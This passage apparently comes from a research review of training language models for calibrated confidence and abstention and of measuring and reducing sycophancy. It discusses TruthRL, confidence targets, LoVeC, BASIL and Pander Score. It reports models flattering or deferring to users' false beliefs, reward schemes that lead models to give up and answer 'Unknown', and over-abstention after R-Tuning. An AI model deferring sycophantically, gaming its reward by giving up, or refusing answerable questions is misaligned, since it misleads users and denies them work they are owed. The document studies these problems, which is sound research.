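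On CRAG's comparison questions, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", models are prone to guess one of the two options. TruthRL cut false answers to these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly by increasing right answers, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Abstentions rose by only 4 points.

The trained model still answered too often on MuSiQue, the hardest question set. Without documents, it answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so about a third of its answers were right. It would have earned more points by abstaining every time.

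Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain, but the model may then abstain far too often on new subjects. Using a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model on the labels. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 83.0% it solved before training.

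*CalibraRL* (2026) also trains models to answer from documents or abstain. It estimates confidence from the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, which requires no extra prompts or samples. Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA that this average can be far too high after ordinary training for correctness alone.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

TruthRL fixes the confidence threshold for answering during training, but a doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues suggested writing the threshold into the prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to follow such prompts. They drew a random threshold t for each question and penalised a wrong answer by t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raised the expected score only if the model's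 chance of being right was above t.

The training failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too much even when the target was zero. Wu and colleagues suspected that training on so many different targets was too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the same step that caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Suppose half of the model's attempts at a question are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". The rewards are −1 and 0 with a confidence target of 50%, and −9 and 0 with a target of 90%. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect in such a group. Only groups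 that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and these were rare.

Without the division, the results are ±0.5 for the lower target and ±4.5 for the higher one. The target now matters, but questions with high targets can dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrink the rewards for high targets. By the end of training, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This scaling doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile.

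They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. Raising the target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the 90% target. As a share of all questions, false answers fell from roughly 26% to 10%, and right answers fell from roughly 55% to 41%.

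The training hardly affected the model's accuracy when the prompt required an answer to every question. The model answered 57.4% correctly, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only on correctness. On the mathematics competition AIME, low targets removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

The method worked badly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. He and colleagues measured how far the accuracy of the given answers fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. A model that was wrong every time would fall short by 45 points on average, and their larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell short by 37. It abstained more than a model trained only on correctness, but it was still poor at choosing which questions to answer. They attribute errors on such questions mostly to missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for telling questions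 it can answer from those it can't. A well-calibrated model that lacked the knowledge would abstain on nearly all of these questions.

### Stating a confidence and applying the threshold afterwards

After their failed attempt, Wu and colleagues had the model state a confidence p and used a separate program to withhold the answer if p was below the user's target t. For a given p, the program shows the answer for every target from 0 up to p. If we use the scaled rewards of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, the averages over all targets are p − p²/2 and −p²/2. Doubling these gives 2p − p² and −p², which is the RLCR reward of correctness minus the Brier score. Training with that reward therefore trains the model for every target at once.

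Wu and colleagues used this reward to train another small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. It solved 39.5% of them, compared with 36.1% for a model trained only on correctness. They also measured how often a 50% threshold led to the right decision, either showing a right answer or withholding a wrong one. It did so 78% of the time for the new model and 39% for the correctness-trained model. Users would therefore have seen false answers in at most 22% of the new model's responses, compared with 60.5% if none had been withheld.

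He and colleagues compared the two approaches by applying thresholds to the confidences of an RLCR model. With 30-billion-parameter models, the two approaches made about the same number of errors when they answered the same share of questions. The model that read its target from the prompt could abstain more when a user asked for very high reliability. It also allowed finer adjustment, because the RLCR model only stated confidences in steps of ten percentage points. The choice of approach seems to matter less than whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

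### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Putting too much weight on confidence can make a model stop trying. Tan and colleagues tested a reward of correctness minus twice the Brier score. A model with a probability c of being right, which reports c honestly, then expects

c − 2c(1 − c) = c(2c − 1).

This is negative whenever c is below 50%. The model can instead get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, so it does better by giving up on hard questions.

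They trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing. Accuracy was lower than with correctness-only training, at 53% instead of 63% on easy questions, 23% instead of 43% on medium ones and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. In some runs with rewards of this kind, the model ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

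With the ordinary weight on the Brier score, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c), or c². This is positive whenever c is above zero, so the model earns more reward by trying to answer than by giving up, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training in most of the experiments. A developer who looked only at calibration or the number of confident falsehoods could mistake the model that gave up for a great success.

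### Does asking the model to abstain work as well?

Instructing a model takes much less work than training it, but the evidence suggests that plain instructions don't work well. Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models that wrong answers would be penalised, but the models still answered so often that their scores were negative. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on correctness hardly changed its behaviour when the target changed. That model had learned in training that answering could only help, so it may be unusually hard to change with an instruction.

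*I-CALM* (2026) develops a more elaborate prompt for models that users can't retrain. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, states the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds principles about humility and truthfulness.

Simple procedures can do better than a one-line instruction. For example, Kalai and colleagues removed many wrong answers without any training by checking whether two answers agreed. Wei and colleagues sampled many responses from the untrained Llama model and took the most common one. With more samples, false answers became rarer, and right answers and abstentions became more common. After ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy, the model almost never abstained, however many samples they took.

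These results suggest that the untrained model already contains some of the information needed for abstaining. Training is still useful because sampling several responses takes more compute for every question, while a trained model can answer or abstain in a single attempt.

### Marking doubtful sentences in long answers

A model asked for a biography may be able to write most of it accurately and have low confidence in only two dates. Answering "I don't know" would leave out the accurate parts, and a single confidence for the whole text would help little because it wouldn't show which dates to check.

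*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines calibration by the forecasts people make after reading a model's text. Readers give probabilities for the answers to related questions, and the model is linguistically calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability are right. This allows training on whole passages, because a proper scoring rule can score the forecasts even though it can't score prose. It also makes calibration depend on the reader. If a biography says that its subject "probably" studied in Vienna, one reader may take this as 60% and another as 90%.

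Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, instead train the model to write a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A second model compares each sentence with reference documents and gives it a factuality score on the same scale. After dividing both numbers by 10, the main part of the reward for a sentence with factuality f and confidence c is based on

f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c).

For a completely false sentence, this is −0.1 at a confidence of 10% and −2.3 at 90%.

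Zhang and colleagues reward the model for giving a false sentence a low number, so that a reader can spot it, but they don't penalize the false sentence itself. They add smaller rewards for other qualities, such as being informative. A model trained this way could therefore label every falsehood correctly and still leave just as many in the text. Software could then delete every sentence below a chosen number, but this would again remove some true statements along with the false ones.

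One version of the method can't draw on new knowledge. The researchers take a text the model has already written and make two copies, one with the checker's scores and one with random wrong scores, then train the model to prefer the first. Because the sentences are identical in both copies, the model learns only which scores to attach to them.

They report that their models were better calibrated than the alternatives on three sets of long questions, including subjects outside the training data, and about 20 times faster than methods that compare many sampled texts. The labels come from the checking model, so its mistakes would also affect the confidences. A score for a whole sentence can be ambiguous. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" is half right, since she won two. If the checker gives it 5 out of 10, the model learns to write 5, and a reader can't tell whether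 half the sentence is false or all of it has an even chance of being true.

Wu and colleagues tried to get confidences for the individual steps of a mathematical solution using only the final answer. Their first idea was to multiply the confidences of all the steps and score the product. But the product can be low even when the model is overconfident in the individual steps. If a wrong solution has ten steps with 80% confidence each, the product is only 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution. Scoring the lowest confidence instead forces the model to give at least one step in a wrong solution a low confidence, ideally the step most likely to be wrong.

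Training with the second method made the model better at labelling its errors but did not reduce them. The chance that a right step had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 62% to 79%, while the share of right steps went from 56% to 54%. GPT-5 judged whether each step was right.

### Using a truth predictor to check another model's answers

A model that outputs only probabilities can't hallucinate in prose, but it could be used to limit what a chatbot asserts. Suppose a user asks when a town's first tram line opened. The chatbot drafts three answers, and the predictor assigns probabilities of 55% to 1893, 30% to 1898 and 5% to 1903. With a threshold of 50%, the chatbot would answer 1893. With a threshold of 90%, it would reply that it doesn't know, or show all three dates with their probabilities. Either threshold would also stop the chatbot from asserting a guessed birthday, since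 the predictor would give any single date a probability of only about 1/365.

Experiments with models that score their own answers suggest that choosing by confidence can also raise accuracy. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that using the stated confidences to choose among them improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that choosing by confidence worked better than taking the most common answer. This helps only if one of the sampled answers is right, because the predictor can reject false answers but can't supply the true one.

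Some false statements would still get through. If the predictor has learned a popular misconception, it will give it a high probability. Drafting more candidates also makes it more likely that a false one receives too high a probability, so a predictor that is calibrated on ordinary statements may be overconfident about the candidates it rates highest.

Long texts are harder still. If a program accepts 20 sentences that each have a 95% chance of being true, one will be false on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. Checking sentences one at a time also misses misleading omissions. "Of 100 patients who took the drug, 90 recovered" may be true, but it gives the wrong impression if 95 of 100 recovered without it.

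### What do tests of leading models show?

Wu and colleagues asked several leading models from 2025 for answers and confidences on SimpleQA. They also tested their own small model, trained only on mathematics. "Right decisions" again means showing right answers and withholding wrong ones at a confidence threshold of 50%.

| Model | Right answers | Right decisions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
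| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 54.7% | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 55.1% | 0.327 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 72.9% | 0.178 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 65.8% | 0.214 |
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 6.2% | 14.2% | 0.762 |
| Small Qwen3 model, trained on confidence | 5.8% | 54.0% | 0.341 |

In this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its confidences were almost useless for catching its errors. GPT-5 answered fewer correctly but would have given users far fewer false answers with the threshold in place.

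The small model learned nothing new about the facts in SimpleQA, but its confidences improved greatly on a subject it hadn't trained on. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The improvement supports only a weaker version of this claim, because with a confidence threshold of 50%, the trained model would still have shown false answers to at least 40% of the questions. Abstaining on every question would have been the right decision 94% of the time.

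*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve other models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a score that heavily penalizes confident errors. An answer with confidence s scores s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. At 99% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −3.62. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer scores zero.

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a user who relied on their confidences would have done worse than one who ignored every answer. The models did much better on multiple-choice medical questions, where the large ones scored above zero. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of AIME problems and scored −5.06, so it must have given some wrong answers a confidence well above 99%.

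Two cheap remedies helped: asking for several possible answers with a probability for each and keeping the most likely, and adjusting the confidences afterwards.

Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how often today's best systems hallucinate. They also don't show how much of GPT-5's advantage came from training on confidence.

Some large developers are at least experimenting with such training. Researchers at ByteDance worked on both experiments with confidence targets, and researchers at Meta worked on TruthRL. They used open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so their work isn't evidence that either company trains its own products this way. TypeSafe says it trains Jev for calibration, but Jev's results don't show whether the same training would make a chatbot hallucinate less.

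## Does it reduce sycophancy?

A truth-prediction objective does not reward a model for agreeing with the user. If a user insists that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the model raises its probability for that claim from 0.01 to 0.60, its Brier score worsens by 0.36. Preference training might reward the same change, since Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views.

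Removing this incentive does not by itself remove a habit of agreeing too readily, which a model may have picked up from earlier preference training or from the many conversations in human text where people give way. Truth scoring can correct this habit only if it affects the model's answers during training. If every training prompt is a bare statement with no objections, a model that would give way to any objection scores as well as one that wouldn't.

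Developers therefore need training prompts in which users state opinions, and it matters how often those opinions are right. If users in training are right 90% of the time, the model will learn to defer to users, and will do so too much with people who are right less often.

### How far should a user's opinion move the model?

A user's opinion is usually some evidence, so a model should often move towards it. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.90, and the user says that it is false. Such users say this of 30% of true statements and 60% of false ones. Bayes' rule gives

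0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.82.

These users reject false statements twice as often as true ones, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.82 is correct when a user rejects the statement. A fall to 0.30 is sycophancy, because it would be justified only if users rejected false statements 21 times as often as true ones.

The Brier score penalises a model for changing its probability too much or too little, but in this case the penalty for changing it too much is far larger. The expected score is 0.149 for a model that reports 0.82, 0.155 for one that stays at 0.90, and 0.417 for one that drops to 0.30. If the user then repeats the objection more angrily, the model should stay at about 0.82, because repetition adds almost no evidence. A good argument or a reliable source could justify lowering the probability further.

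Many definitions of sycophancy don't consider whether the user's belief is evidence about the right answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Under this definition, an evaluator needs to know the truth, and a model that agrees blindly with a user who happens to be right doesn't count as sycophantic. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), which tries to reduce sycophancy by steering components inside the network, measures how far a stated belief shifts the model between two answers and sets a target of zero. That target is reasonable if the user knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't, but it would be a bad one for a doctor describing her own patient.

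### Separating sycophancy from reasonable updating

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy as a shift in a model's probability estimate beyond what the evidence justifies. The model estimates the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, then with a prediction from a named third party, and then with the same prediction from the user. The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether an action is socially acceptable in a given country. The third party's opinion should count for about as much as the user's, so the paper treats any extra shift when the prediction comes from the user as sycophancy.

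In GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32 on average, and the user's opinion raised them by only 0.08 more. Starting from 50%, the third party's opinion would raise the probability to 58% and the user's would raise it to 60%, so most of the movement was a general response to opinions. In Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, and the user's raised the log-odds by 0.62 more. The comparison is imperfect because a prompt that mentions only the third party's opinion may hint that the user shares it.

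A second measure checks whether the model's probabilities fit together. Atwell and colleagues ask for the model's prior probability of an outcome, and for the probability of some evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false. They calculate the posterior from these numbers and compare it with the model's stated posterior. This needs no truth labels, so it works for moral questions too. However, a model with an absurd prior can get a perfect score. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so a justified response to that opinion can count as an error.

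User pressure made this error larger when a model had already changed its estimate too much, but usually made it smaller when the model had changed it too little. For example, if a model's own numbers imply a probability of 0.75 but it gives 0.60, user pressure that raises its answer to 0.70 looks like an improvement. Atwell and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reason.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure sycophancy in ordinary prose. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, worded as if from users, some of whom seem to believe the claim and some of whom seem to doubt it. AI judges estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is the slope of the reply's support against the prompt's, in log-odds, multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user. They chose claims on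 which users were unlikely to have new evidence and removed prompts that supplied any, so a good model should score close to zero.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

In the second column, the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true or casts doubt on it. In conversation, GLM-5.2 would give an evenly balanced claim a probability of about 40% if the user seems 20% sure of it, and about 60% if the user seems 80% sure. When the user gives instructions, those probabilities would be about 27% and 73%.

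The low scores show that chatbots can avoid most of this behaviour in conversation without LawZero's design, but not which part of the training was responsible. Botas and colleagues also warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

### What happens to confidence under pressure

A model can be both calibrated and sycophantic. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, gave models a suggested answer along with each question. When every suggestion was wrong, four models became 21 to 45 percentage points less accurate at forecasting how conversations would end. When every suggestion was right, they became 18 to 42 points more accurate.

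They then estimated the chance that each final answer was right by adjusting the model's token probabilities or stated confidence to fit labelled examples. On the forecasting task, these estimates had better Brier scores with suggestions than without, even when every suggestion was wrong. This may be partly because very low accuracy is easy to predict. If accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the average accuracy improves from 0.24 to 0.16.

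Sicilia and colleagues also developed a version of the adjustment that accounts for whether the user made a suggestion and how sure the user claimed to be. On factual questions with only correct suggestions, it explained 13% of the variation in whether answers were right, compared with 2% for the standard adjustment. This version can warn users about a doubtful answer, but it doesn't change the answer.

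Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested a language model's confidence while sending it messages designed to persuade it to change its answer to a question. They also trained a probe to estimate, from the model's activations, the chance that an answer is right. The table shows calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

| Source of the confidence | First answer | After one persuasive message |
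|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6.4% | 26.4% |
| Stated confidence | 22.0% | 41.7% |
| P(True) | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Probe trained on all turns together | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Probe trained on each turn separately | 5.0% | 2.3% |

The last two rows differ because of the training targets. Zhang and colleagues grouped answers with similar token probabilities and trained the probe to predict each group's accuracy. Suppose answers with a token probability of 80% are right 80% of the time before persuasion but only 50% of the time after it. If a group contains equal numbers of each, the target is 65%, which is too low for answers given before persuasion and too high for those given after. Including user pressure in the training data was therefore not enough, because the targets also had to distinguish answers given under pressure from other answers.

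A probe trained on trivia worked nearly as well on two other sets of questions. However, the overall Brier score improved only modestly, from 0.222 for token probabilities to 0.200 for the better probe. The probe learned how often persuaded answers are wrong, but it was still not very good at identifying which ones.

The probe did not change the language model, so the probe alone could not stop the model from giving in to persuasion. Zhang and colleagues used the probe's estimates, together with the scores of words from the first answer, to help choose each word of the reply. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable over several rounds of persuasion, and the method did better than a prompt reminding the model to be careful. But the method deliberately gives weight to the first answer, so it could also make it harder to correct a model that already resists correction.

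### Training on truth, then adding user pressure

The most informative experiment would train one copy of a chatbot with a truth score and another without it, then have users contradict both. Such tests appear rare. The RLCR and TruthRL results, for example, come from questions in which no user argues for an answer.

Atwell and colleagues came fairly close with Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, they selected the 600 cases in which the model's answer best matched the posterior implied by its own numbers, then trained the model to give the same answer when a third party or the user added an opinion. For BayesDPO, they trained the model to prefer the more consistent answer in each pair. The table shows the average movement in log-odds towards the stated opinion, first when they asked once and then when they asked five times.

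| Training | Extra movement for user, asked once | Total movement, asked once | Extra movement for user, asked five times | Total movement, asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Both methods reduced the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion. But BayesSFT made the model follow third parties much more, so when the researchers asked five times, its total movement was larger than before training. BayesDPO reduced total movement on both measures.

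These results support truth training only indirectly. The methods rewarded consistency with the model's own starting beliefs, which may be false. The training prompts also included user opinions, and the model was trained to give the same answer whatever the opinion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on the truth of ordinary statements, without user opinions in its training prompts, would resist pressure from users. It also tested only one very small model.

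*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the answers. It proves that a truthful report gets the highest expected reward if the other responses in the group are also truthful. A sycophantic model may violate this condition by giving several responses with the same bias.

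*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the reverse: it rewarded Qwen3-8B for sycophancy, then measured its calibration. The calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The training was short, so longer training might have a larger effect. The result fits the finding that sycophancy and poor calibration can occur separately. If so, a good calibration score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

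### What if the model isn't seeking approval?

The argument from incentives assumes that models agree with users because training rewarded them for pleasing people. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that much factual sycophancy instead comes from a general tendency to give too much weight to claims in the prompt.

Researchers took exam questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed a user's claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed a claim from an apparently reliable source much more often than a user's. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

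In another test, the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness. In one version, they added that the user would see the answer, and in the other, that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both versions.

This suggests that models don't change their factual answers much to please whoever will see them. Preference training could still cause sycophancy, since it could create a habit that persists when the user can't see the answer. Truth training could also still reduce it, because telling a model how it will be scored is very different from training it with that score. But if the cause is misplaced trust, removing the reward for approval won't be enough, because the model also has to learn how much to trust each source.

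### Other remedies

Shapira and colleagues found that simple remedies for sycophancy tend to make models less likely to change their answers. In half of the questions in their comparison, the model had answered wrongly and the suggested answer was right. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5, the less sycophantic model, was also much less likely to accept good corrections.

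Prompts that warned against sycophancy lowered the rates of deference to both users and reliable sources, although the prompts mentioned only the user. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs, also lowered both rates. Across these methods, the drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in deference to reliable sources (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two open ones).

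The researchers also set 1,000 weights to zero in each of the open models, choosing the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, and performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same when the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples.

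Changes to the training data can have the same side effect. Developers might write synthetic examples in which users' opinions are equally likely to favour true and false statements. Those opinions carry no information about which statements are true, so the model does best on that data by ignoring them. If developers instead tell raters to mark down agreement with the user in preference data, the model may learn to disagree even when the user is right.

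*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries a different approach. A model checks users' answers to one-digit addition problems, and its reward includes a bonus for agreeing. A label in the prompt shows the size of the bonus, which is always medium or large during training. At deployment, the label is set to zero. The training is meant to make the model associate agreement with suggestible evaluators, so that it stops agreeing when the label describes a strict one. This depends on the model generalizing to a label it never saw in training.

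A truth objective could penalize a model for rejecting good corrections as well as for accepting bad ones. If training included users and sources of varying reliability, the model would score best by moving its estimate to 0.82 for the users in the earlier example and further for a trustworthy expert. Developers would need correct labels and a realistic mix of people who are right, wrong and unsure. No experiment has yet shown that a large chatbot learns this from such training.

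### Sycophancy without false statements

A truth score can't correct "What a lovely poem!" if it only expresses a taste. A chatbot could therefore have perfectly calibrated factual beliefs and still praise every poem. Developers could replace some of this praise with a factual question, such as whether most editors of a given magazine would reject the poem, but the user might not ask it.

Selective emphasis is harder to catch because every sentence can be true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a number rule, which was "even numbers". Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" can receive 8, 10, 12 as an example. These numbers fit both rules, so they don't expose the mistake. On average, feedback that confirmed people's guesses raised their confidence by 9.5 points, while disconfirming feedback lowered it by 20.6. An ordinary GPT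 model raised it by 5.4 points, which was not significantly different from the effect of confirming feedback. Among people who never found the rule, confirming feedback still raised confidence by 10.5 points.

To catch this with a truth score, developers would have to score what the reader concludes from the whole reply. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* does something similar by scoring readers' forecasts, but those readers would have to start with the user's mistaken guess.

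A chatbot can also accept a false assumption while carrying out a task. Botas and colleagues imagine a doctor who asks for a report supporting a patient's discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". Scoring a model's answers to direct questions wouldn't teach it to challenge that assumption. But a model can do the task and also correct the error. When a prompt asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated figure, while Claude Fable 5 used one that the research supported.

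There may be no correct amount of agreement on matters of taste or value. If a user says she loves red, that makes "you would probably enjoy a red kitchen" more likely to be true, but not "red is the best colour". A model could also endorse each user's moral views in turn. Atwell and colleagues can test whether the model's probabilities are consistent, but consistency doesn't determine which moral view is right.

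Reducing sycophancy about false factual claims may not reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal judgements. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that either shares a mechanism with factual sycophancy.

### LawZero's claim about its Predictor

LawZero argues that its Predictor never has an incentive to produce answers that please people, because its training signal doesn't depend on how anyone reacts. It also claims a user can't make the guardrailed Predictor sycophantic by writing "I believe", since contextualization would record the statement only as something the user said. LawZero reports no test of either claim and says its assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing".

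The argument about incentives is convincing if training follows the rule, but a Predictor could still defer too much to users without any incentive to please them. It has to estimate how reliable users are, and it would learn this mostly from people who published their claims, who may differ from chatbot users. The words "I believe" should also have some effect on its estimate. In the earlier example, the probability should fall to 0.82, but whether the Predictor would give that number needs to be tested.

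Contextualization has to work when people use the system, not only on the training data. If a program passes on the user's claim as an established fact, the Predictor will treat it as true.

A system that returns only a number can't flatter anyone in prose. But most people will want explanations and advice, so a company might have users talk to a chatbot that consults the Predictor. If the Predictor gives a novel a 3% chance of finding a publisher, the chatbot could leave out the number and praise the opening chapter.
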